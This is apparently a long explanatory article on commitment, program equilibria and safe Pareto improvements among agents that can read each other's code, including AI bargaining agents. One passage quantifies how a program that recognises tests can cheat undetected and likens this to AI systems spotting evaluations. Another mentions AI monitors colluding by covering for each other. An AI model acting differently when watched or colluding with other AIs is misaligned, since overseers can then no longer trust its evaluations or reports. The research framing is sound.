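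Two identical LDT agents can expect at most $5 each, because the game is symmetric. If a rock with "$9" painted on it replaces one of them, the other agent sees that it can get at most $1, so it names $1 and the rock gets $9. The rock therefore does better against an LDT agent than another LDT agent would.

According to the post, only a natural rock can win the $9. If an agent copies the rock by turning itself into a machine that always names $9, its opponent can recognise this as an attempt at exploitation and refuse.

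Some commenters reply that this game is unfair, because the payoff depends on how a player decides and not just on what it does. One could equally invent a game that pays $100 to everyone except LDT agents. The post's author answers that playing against an LDT agent should count as a fair problem for a theory that recommends LDT. Another commenter notes that two $9 rocks playing each other would get nothing.

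Calculated refusal is a more direct reply. If the LDT agent names $1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time and otherwise names more, the rock's expected payoff is slightly less than $5, so it no longer does better than an LDT agent would in its place. The author says a more general argument in the post covers agents that don't give in to the rock.

Refusing to yield backfires when the danger is a natural rock, because the refusal deters nobody. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should swerve. But if agents always yield to things that look like boulders, other agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. If the responder can't tell real boulders from these agents, the best policy depends on how common each is.

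Suppose a share n of the responder's opponents are natural $9 rocks. The rest are agents that will demand $9 if the responder always yields, but will split equally if it uses calculated refusal. A responder that always yields gets $1 every time. Calculated refusal gives it about $0.56 against a rock and $5 against everyone else, or

5 − 4.44n

dollars on average. This is more than $1 unless at least 90% of its opponents are natural rocks. The calculation assumes that the other agents know the responder's policy before they make their demands. DiGiovanni points out that agents have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. A committer that binds itself without looking at the responder's policy will demand $9 anyway, and calculated refusal then does no better against it than against a rock.

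## Letting the other side check the commitment

A calculated refusal or a promise can influence the other side only if they know about it and believe it. An agent that has bound itself therefore has to let the other side check what it will do. The most direct way is to hand over its code, but the other side then has to work out how that code will behave, and no method can do this for every program.

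### Why no checker works on every program

Suppose someone has a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will cooperate. We can write a program that defeats it:

1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
2. If the checker answers yes, defect.
3. If it answers no, cooperate.

The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. Moser and colleagues' result about checking self-improvements rests on the same trick.

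A single step can also make a program unpredictable. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and then cooperates. Its last line is clear, but the program reaches that line only if the calculation ends, and no method can determine in every case whether a calculation will end.

A committer can still make itself predictable, because it chooses its own code. Every checker fails on some program, but the committer can avoid writing one of those. Anyone can see what the rule "cooperate if the responder cooperated, otherwise defect" will do. The responder can also protect itself by defecting against any code it can't analyse, as DupocBot does. An agent that wants to cooperate or make a credible threat therefore has a reason to write code that others can easily analyse.

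### A small readable routine

An agent that made all of its code readable could lose much of its ability. In an extreme case, it might turn itself into a regular expression, a simple pattern for matching text. Others could then predict it easily, but it could no longer handle complicated situations. The agent would also have to guess how the other side reads code, because changes that make the code easier for one partner to analyse might make it harder for another. It can at least avoid obscuring its code on purpose, which has little downside.

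A cheaper solution is to write a separate routine for one interaction:

1. The agent writes a short program that covers only the game at hand. It might use FairBot's rule, for example.
2. It gives this program sole control of its action in that game and shows the program to the other side.
3. After the game, it returns to its usual way of making decisions.

The routine needn't restrict the agent much more than an ordinary decision would, since any decision rules out the alternatives. It resembles a government-enforced contract, which binds people only in the matter it covers.

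The other side still has to check that the routine controls the action, and that no hidden code will restore the agent's old behaviour after the inspection. It also has to check when the routine ends. If the agent can switch it off whenever "something unexpected" happens, and decides for itself what counts as unexpected, the promise doesn't bind the agent.

Publishing the routine is also risky, because an opponent can search it for mistakes to exploit. A short routine is likely to contain fewer mistakes, but the lock that makes it credible also prevents the agent from fixing them during the game.

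### When partial knowledge changes nothing

Often the other side can't read the code and has to rely on tests, records or knowledge of who built the agent. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each actual program produces. Under full transparency, the belief puts all the probability on the program the opponent actually submitted. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing and are playing the original game.

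Between these extremes, what matters is whether a player can change its program's behaviour without changing what the opponent sees. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action, there is another program that

- produces the same belief in the opponent, and
- takes that action when it receives that belief.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, reading programs adds nothing to the original game. More exactly, if the players don't randomize, the outcomes of the program equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

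1. Take a program equilibrium in which the committer plays c and the responder plays r. Let c′ be the committer's best reply to r.
2. The committer could submit another program that looks the same to the responder's program but plays c′.
3. The responder's program would receive the same belief and still play r, so the committer would get u(c′, r).
4. In equilibrium, switching programs can't raise the committer's payoff. So c must already be a best reply to r.
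5. The same argument shows that r is a best reply to c, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

In the other direction, players can reach any such Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that always play its actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In Chicken, the drivers can no longer agree that both will swerve, which leaves only the two outcomes in which one goes straight and the other swerves.

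Steps 1 to 4 use only the committer's undetectable deviations, which are enough to destroy cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the committer can cheat unseen, it defects in every equilibrium, so the responder does better by defecting too. Being able to read the responder's code perfectly doesn't help the committer here if the responder can't tell what the committer will do.

### Seeing only how a program behaves in tests

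Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma sees only how the other's program answers ten test inputs, and the real game uses an input that isn't among them. Both players might submit programs that cooperate with any program that cooperated in all ten tests, and each would get 3. But the committer could submit a program that gives the same ten answers and defects in the real game. The responder's program would receive the same test answers and cooperate, so the committer would get 4. The responder can do the same. By the theorem, both players defect in equilibrium, just as they would without tests.

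Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the program can't tell the tests from the real game. They compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

A simple calculation shows how good at this a cheater has to be. Suppose it cooperates when it recognises a test and defects otherwise, and it never mistakes the real game for a test. It recognises each test with probability s, independently of the others, and the responder cooperates only if the program passes all n tests. The cheater then gets 4 with probability sⁿ and 1 otherwise, or

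1 + 3sⁿ

on average. An honest program gets 3, so cheating pays if sⁿ is above 2/3. With one test, s must be above 67%. With ten, it must be above 96%. More tests therefore help against an imperfect cheater, but no number of them helps if one feature gives them all away.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much the eight programs from their simulation of evolution have to know about each other before they can cooperate. Four of the programs run their opponent against simple programs and choose an action based on the result. TitForTatBot, for example, copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

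Each belief puts more probability on programs that resemble the actual opponent. The experiments measure resemblance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight programs a given program and the actual opponent treat differently, and the syntactic measure compares the structure of their code.

A program with caution α cooperates if it believes, with probability at least α, that its opponent is one with which it would cooperate. This makes DupocBot exploitable, because its proofs are about programs the opponent might be, and the real opponent may be a different one.

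The transparency level t is the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so at t = 0.48 the belief removes about 1.44 bits. Duclaux and colleagues raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution. At each step they computed the equilibria and again simulated evolution from randomly chosen populations.

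The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With the behavioural measure and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ends there. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges under the behavioural measure, where they cycle and cooperate mutually about 20% of the time.

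More cautious programs need more transparency. A program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. Without full transparency, it always assigns some probability to facing DefectBot, so it can't cooperate if it would defect against DefectBot.

These thresholds depend on the library. A player who switches programs can choose only among the eight, and none was written to look like DupocBot and then defect. A committer free to write any program could try to build such an imitation. The results also assume one answer to the open question about proof length. Under the other answer, programs still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution they also reach it in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

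The people running the agents don't always want more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation means covering for each other. A designer who wants to prevent this might limit what the agents can learn about one another.

### Seeing only how similar the other player is

Programs can cooperate even if each sees only a single number that measures how differently it and its opponent make the present decision. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this setting in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. A mediator might supply the number, or the programs might learn that they come from the same code base.

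In their main example, each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it receives is at most that threshold. This difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the program with the lower threshold cooperates with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 1/2.

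If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both programs always cooperate. Suppose the committer lowers its threshold by a small amount d:

- The gap grows to d, so the responder's program cooperates with probability 1 − d.
- The committer's program now has a lower threshold and also sees a larger difference, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2d.
- In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the committer gains 1 for each unit of probability with which it defects and loses 3 for each unit with which the responder does. Its payoff is 3 + 2d − 3d = 3 − d.

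The committer therefore loses by lowering its threshold. Raising it doesn't help either, because the gap would again make the responder sometimes defect. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. With both at 1/2, for instance, each program cooperates half the time and each player gets 2. If both thresholds are zero or lower, the programs always defect, which is an equilibrium too.

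Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, programs can reach any outcome that gives each player at least its floor. Their proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submit exactly the intended programs and 1 otherwise. This is essentially CliqueBot, except that the measure, rather than the program, compares the texts.

Their second theorem covers more natural measures in symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike and assign the smallest differences to exact copies. A large difference must reveal little about the opponent except that it is different. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs. This helps with choosing among equilibria, which full transparency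 makes harder by adding so many.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether small neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns learning to do as well as possible against each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, which taught it to cooperate with the copies and defect against the rest. The networks cooperated almost fully after this practice, but partly unlearned it once they trained against each other. They settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

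*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines similarity as the probability b that the other player changes its action in the same way if this player does. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who considers defecting from mutual cooperation therefore expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 4 = 4 − 3b.

This is no better than the 3 from cooperating if b is at least 1/3. With b = 0, the symmetric equilibria are the same as in the original game, and with b = 1, exact copies choose the action that is best for both if both take it.

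A causal decision theorist would object to this definition because it counts a change in the other player's action as a reason even though the first player doesn't cause it. The objection doesn't apply to Oesterheld and colleagues' model, where the players choose programs in advance and changing a program changes the number its opponent sees.

Both approaches need a similarity measure that covers the decision at hand. If two programs can share almost all their code and still differ in the one line that chooses the action, a high code-similarity score is weak evidence of what either will do. A player might then be able to deviate without being detected, despite the high score.

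### Disclosing private information on conditions

A player may also need to reveal facts about itself before the two sides can agree, and doing so may be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries, North and South, on the verge of war. North offers a split of a territory worth 1, and South accepts or goes to war. South knows whether its army is strong or weak, but North doesn't.

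Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and South would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. South then expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. North thinks a strong army has a probability of 1/4. It has two sensible offers:

- If it offers 0.6, South always accepts and North keeps 0.4.
- If it offers 0.2, only a weak South accepts. North keeps 0.8 three times in four and gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war otherwise, or 0.65 on average.

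North makes the low offer, and a strong South goes to war. Yet both would prefer a split of 0.7 for South and 0.3 for North.

A strong South could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which North would then attack. Once North knew South was strong, North would offer only 0.6, which is no more than South expects from war. So South keeps the inspectors out, and war happens even though South could have proved its strength.

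Conditional disclosure solves this. South reveals its army only if North has bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong South and 0.2 to a weak one, and never to attack the weak point. North then gets 0.3 from a strong South and 0.8 from a weak one, for an average of 0.675 instead of 0.65. A strong South gets 0.7 instead of 0.6.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments like this can sustain any payoffs the players can reach together, provided each player, whatever its private information, gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. Each player's commitment has these parts:

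1. Reveal private information to every player that has made the expected commitment.
2. If everyone has made it, play the agreed actions.
3. If one player hasn't, punish that player and reveal nothing to it.

Secrecy matters in the last step because a player that knew the others' private information might be able to avoid the punishment.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program for this that doesn't require exact copies. It extends the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε it discloses without checking, and otherwise it simulates the others to see whether they disclose and cooperate. Shared random numbers make the programs stop simulating at the same time. A player that submits a different program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 0.01 and 23% if ε is 0.1.

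Sharing code may also let the other side read an agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. Miller and colleagues propose a similar program that reads each agent's code and reveals only that agent's utility function.

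All these methods require confidence that the code an agent inspects is the code the other agent will run. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that independently trained neural networks may be unable to interpret each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

### What readability costs

Miller and colleagues' castle example shows what an agent can lose by becoming readable. An agent known to be honest loses the castle whenever the castle is weak, while one known to lie suffers raids but keeps it. If strong and weak castles are equally likely, honesty is better only when a raid destroys more than half the castle's value.

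The answer depends on how likely the castle is to be strong. Say the castle is worth V and is strong with probability p, and an attacker who can't tell whether it is strong still only raids. The agent then does better by being honest when the loss from a raid is greater than (1 − p)V. With a castle worth 10 and a loss of 2 from a raid, honesty is better if p is above 0.8. An agent that usually has good news to report therefore gains more from being readable.

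The honest agent can't protect itself by staying silent. Suppose castles come in five grades and attackers treat stronger ones better. An agent with a top-grade castle announces it. Attackers then infer that a silent agent's castle is grade four or lower, so an agent with a grade-four castle announces that too, and so on until only agents with the weakest castles stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that it can fail if disclosure has a downside of its own or if others aren't sure the agent can prove anything. South is another exception, because it can't prove its strength without also revealing its weak point.

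*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a related risk in a model where one side can show evidence to the other. In some equilibria, the side with the evidence does worse than if disclosure were impossible.

Miller and colleagues point out that an agent's actions may reveal some of its goals even if it never shows its code. To hide them, it would have to give up some of its payoff by acting at random or against its own interests. Readable goals also help enemies, because an opponent that knows an agent's payoffs can use the algorithm for conditional commitments to calculate the most profitable threat against it.

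An agent can also exploit enemies that read its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents and visibly gives itself a strong aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies make green paperclips to hurt it, and so produce more of the paperclips it originally wanted.

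## When both sides commit

A commitment usually helps because the other side can still adapt to it. In Chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel gets 4 if the other driver can swerve. If both have thrown away their wheels, they crash and get 0 each. Miller and colleagues describe the same failure in bargaining. Two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has given itself an enormous penalty for accepting less than 80% will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two agents with this penalty get nothing.

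Two agents can commit to incompatible demands without either being reckless. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's.

They could try to avoid this by dropping their 60% demands if they see an incompatible commitment. But an AI that knows the other will back down has a reason to demand more. Each AI may therefore prefer a commitment it can't withdraw.

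### Rules that contradict each other

Two players can both keep their unconditional commitments, though the outcome may be bad. If the commitments are conditional, keeping both may be impossible. In the earlier example from Harrenstein and colleagues, every pair of actions breaks one of the two players' rules.

Tennenholtz's programs avoid the problem because they depend on each other's text and always halt. Harrenstein and colleagues instead have the players commit in a fixed order, and each player's rule can depend only on the actions of players who commit later. The last player to commit chooses an action, and the earlier players' rules then determine everyone else's actions.

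### Whether it pays to commit first

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits first to a single action loses, because the other player sees the action and picks one that beats it. But a player who commits first to a conditional rule can bind itself to play whatever beats the other player's choice. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that with two players and conditional commitments, committing first never hurts.

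The algorithm for a single committer shows that if the committer goes first, it can enforce any outcome that gives the responder at least M, the most the responder can secure against the harshest replies. If the responder commits first instead, it can get at least M by binding itself to the right action, so any other rule it chooses must also give it at least M. The committer could have enforced that same outcome by going first, so going first is never worse for it than going second.

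The table shows what happens in the six earlier games under each order, with the committer's payoff first as before.

| Game | Committer binds itself first | Responder binds itself first |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Chicken | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Matching pennies | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Threat Game | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Combined Game | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the order makes no difference, so neither player has a reason to rush to go first. In the other four games, both players want to go first, and if both act as though they did, the result can be worse than under either order. For example, in the Threat Game, if the committer is bound to answer top with right and the responder is bound to play top, both get 0.

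With three players, going first can hurt. In another game from Harrenstein and colleagues, Row and Mat always get the same payoff. Mat decides only whether to help, and this matters only if Row plays top and Col plays left. The payoffs are in the order Row, Col, Mat:

| | Col plays left | Col plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 1, 2 if Mat helps; 0, 1, 0 if not | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |

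Suppose Mat commits first, Col second and Row last. Mat can't punish Col for playing right, because Mat's action has no effect there. Col binds itself to play right whatever Row does. Row then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom, and Mat gets 1.

Now suppose Row commits first and Mat last. Row commits to top, so Col would get 1 from left and 0 from right. Col plays left, Mat helps, and Row and Mat get 2 each. Mat gets 2 whenever Row commits before Col and 1 otherwise, regardless of when Mat itself commits. So in a larger group, an agent may gain more by helping an ally commit early than by rushing to commit itself.

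### Commitments about commitments

A rule can also depend on the other players' rules instead of their actions. Harrenstein and colleagues call this an inductive commitment. It solves the earlier three-player game in which Mat needed a coin toss. In that game, Mat gets 2 only if Row plays bottom, but Col can threaten to leave Row with 0 for doing so, and no rule that depends only on actions gets Mat its 2.

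Mat can instead commit to a rule about Col's threat. If Row plays top, Mat will be generous to Row if Col has made the threat and harsh if it hasn't. This changes what Col gains from threatening:

- If Col makes the threat, Row plays top and gets 4, while Col gets at most 1.
- If Col doesn't make it, Row gets 3 from bottom and 1 from top, so it plays bottom. Col gets 3 and Mat gets 2.

Col therefore makes no threat. Agents that can read each other's code are well suited to commitments like this, because the code contains the whole rule, not just the action it produces. When two players commit in a fixed order, these commitments add nothing, because the first player's rule can depend only on the second player's action.

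### Commitment races

Harrenstein and colleagues take the order of commitment as given. If agents can choose when to bind themselves, they may compete to be first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this race could push them into commitments they have barely thought about. His argument concerns consequentialists, whom he defines as agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about.

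Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many further threats. An agent that binds itself first can therefore largely control what a later one does. Kokotajlo adds that which agent is "first" depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not on clock time.

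Thinking longer helps an agent choose a better commitment, but it also gives the others time to commit. Each agent gains by binding itself early, although all would do better if everyone waited and learned more.

A small model of Chicken shows how large the loss can be. Suppose each driver decides whether to throw away the steering wheel without knowing the other's decision. If only one does it, the other sees this and swerves. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium of the original game, which is worth 2 to each. Let k be the probability that the other driver throws away the wheel. Throwing away one's own yields 4(1 − k), and keeping it yields k + 2(1 − k) = 2 − k. These are equal when k is 2/3. In the symmetric equilibrium, both drivers therefore throw away their wheels four times in nine. Each gets 4/3 on average, which is less than the 2 each would get if neither could commit.

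Defensive commitments can conflict too. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts as bullying any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

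For example, suppose two players are dividing $10, and the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $6.67 and the second about $3.33, two thirds of the most each could use. If each player insists on the solution that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67.

Kokotajlo considers several objections:

- *Advanced AIs would be too clever to make such commitments.* He answers that the pressure acts early, before they have become wise enough to avoid the mistake.
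- *Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans.* An AI could make a devastating commitment by editing its code and could prove it more easily than a person could. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation.
- *An AI that falls for this argument would fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone.* He hopes so but wouldn't count on it.

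He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is big. The argument is also strongest for one-off encounters in games where going first is an advantage, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents don't need to rush to commit.

A forum reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution keeps a slight overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side protects an agent from threats it hasn't seen, but if both sides refuse, each commits without knowing what the other will do, and their commitments can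 conflict.

Updateless agents have this problem too. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so an agent with limited computing power still has to decide how long to think before doing it.

### The folk theorem and the choice among equilibria

Programs that read each other can avoid contradictory rules, but they still have to aim for the same outcome. They have many to choose from, because by Tennenholtz's theorem they can settle on any outcome that the players can reach by independent choices and that gives each player at least its floor. Kalai and colleagues proved a similar result for conditional commitments in 2010. Game theorists call both folk theorems, after older results about repeated games.

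In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, let the committer cooperate with probability q and the responder with probability p. Their average payoffs are

1 + 3p − q for the committer, and 1 + 3q − p for the responder.

Each player's floor is 1, so the theorem covers every pair of cooperation probabilities in which neither is more than three times the other. Mutual cooperation is one such pair. In another, the committer always cooperates and the responder cooperates half the time, which gives the committer 1.5 and the responder 3.5.

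Two programs can sustain this unequal arrangement by checking each other's text. If the other program is the expected one, the committer's program cooperates and the responder's tosses a coin. Otherwise, each defects. The committer gets only 1.5 under this arrangement, but it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine its terms. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that players in repeated games have the same problem of choosing among many equilibria. Players can sometimes talk beforehand and agree on a program to submit. But Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that coordinating is very hard if they write complicated programs independently, perhaps at different times.

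Even players who can talk and sign binding agreements may fail to agree. Each player must compare a proposed agreement with what would happen without it, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* why this is difficult. The players may have no idea how the original game would go, or they may disagree about it. If each driver in Chicken expects to go straight while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 4, and neither will accept an agreement that gives them both 3. Players also have a reason to lie about what they expect, since a driver who claims to expect 4 is in a better position to demand it.

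### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for agreements that don't require this comparison. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, however the original game would have gone.

In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do so with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without. Each country leaves the decision to a representative. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

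| | Demand with army | Refrain with army | Demand unarmed | Refrain unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand with army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both representatives raise one. They then play a form of Chicken in which, if both make demands, the countries go to war and each gets −3. Nobody knows which outcome the representatives will reach.

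The countries can improve on this with matching instructions:

1. Each representative must choose between the two unarmed actions.
2. If both demand the desert, each representative must treat the result as being as bad as war, with a value of −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country.
3. The instructions apply only if the other country has given the same ones. Otherwise, the representative plays the original game.

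To the representatives, the unarmed game now looks the same as the armed one, so they should demand the desert if they would have demanded it in the armed game, and refrain if they would have refrained. When only one demands, or neither does, the countries get the same payoffs as in the armed game. When both demand, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Neither country has to know how likely war was to see that it does at least as well as before.

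The false value in the second instruction is essential. If the representatives used the true payoffs, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that expected the other to back down would then get 1 instead of 2, so it would reject the agreement. The condition in the third instruction is just as important, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5.

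Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose dominated actions, and that removing these actions doesn't change how they play. They also assume that the representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

The second assumption is easier to doubt. People often use labels and context to settle on an equilibrium, so a representative might demand the desert more readily when nobody has an army. An AI that cares only about its assigned payoffs may fit the assumption better.

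Sometimes one player can make the change alone. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots choose which project to work on and share a resource that the first robot is tempted to steal. The second robot guards the resource, which slows both of them down. If the first robot's owner commits it not to steal, the second can stop guarding. The owner also adjusts the first robot's payoffs so that its incentives for choosing between projects stay the same. Otherwise, the commitment might change which projects the robots choose and leave one player worse off.

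### Improvements that leave goals alone

The countries had to give their representatives false payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead let players keep their own goals and play a token game, in which they choose meaningless labels. The players bind themselves in advance to take certain actions, and possibly make payments, depending on which labels they choose. They use this version of Chicken, where the second player has an extra option to concede:

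| | Second player dares | Second player swerves | Second player concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and with payments the players can share it. In the token game, every payoff from the first two columns moves halfway towards 5:

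| | Second player chooses "dare" | Second player chooses "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **First player chooses "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player chooses "dare" and the second "swerve", the second player actually concedes and the first pays the second 3, leaving them with 5 and 3 respectively. If both choose "dare", they randomise between crashing and both swerving so that each gets −2 on average. This outcome has to stay bad so that the rescaled payoffs preserve every comparison between actions. The players should then choose the labels as they would have chosen the original actions. No player ends up with less than in the original game, and every outcome is better for at least one of them.

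The method doesn't always work. In the running example of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve. Their total of 6 is the highest of any outcome, so even with payments, one driver could get more than 3 only if the other got less. The payoff of 3 therefore has to stay fixed. Stretching the other payoffs away from 3 would lower the 1, and squeezing them towards 3 would lower the 4, so no payoff can change, including the 0 for a crash.

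Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that players could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the labels they choose. An improvement then exists in almost every game where the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total, but the players need an outsider willing to bet on the result.

The players also have to be able to trust each other's commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise to give up certain actions. Such a promise would be easier to verify than a representative's private instructions.

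### Surrogate goals

A related remedy for threats is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent originally valued. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) treats it as a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

Suppose a threatener demands 3 from an agent and otherwise will burn down its warehouse. The fire would cost the agent 10 and the threatener 2. The agent gives in 80% of the time. On average, it loses

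0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4,

and the threatener gains 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.

Now the agent changes its goals so that it dislikes seeing a worthless pile of timber burn as much as losing its warehouse. It gives in to threats against the timber just as often. If burning the timber costs the threatener 1.9 instead of 2, the threatener gains 2.02 on average and prefers this threat. By its original goals, the agent now loses only the payments, 2.4 on average, because the timber is worthless.

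Unlike a refusal to give in to any threat, this doesn't hurt the threatener. Nor does it require the agent to judge what a fair demand would be, as calculated refusal does. But it works only under several conditions:

- The threatener has to know about the surrogate goal and believe that the agent really cares about it.
- Carrying out the new threat has to cost the threatener no more than the old one. If it costs much less, making threats becomes more attractive.
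- The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in less often over the timber, the threatener would go back to the warehouse. If it gave in more often, it would pay more than before.

A threatener may also ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. If adopting that goal has changed how the agent responds to ordinary threats, the agent may then do worse than before.

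Miller and colleagues' aversion to green paperclips is a more extreme version, because an attack on the new goal serves the old one. An enemy that simply wanted fewer paperclips, however, would have no reason to make green ones. Miller and colleagues also imagine that green paperclips harm the agent enormously, which could be dangerous. An enemy could threaten to make them and extract larger concessions than before, which would set back the agent's old goals. The new aversion should therefore be about as strong as the concern it protects.

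### When a rational player would agree

A change that benefits everyone if everyone adopts it may still be a bad choice for one player. Someone has to explain why each player, acting on its own beliefs, would adopt it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this for players who do assign probabilities to what others will do. Their players can submit renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

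1. Work out what would happen if every player used its default program.
2. If every player's program proposes the same improvement on that outcome, carry out the improvement.
3. Otherwise, play the default program.

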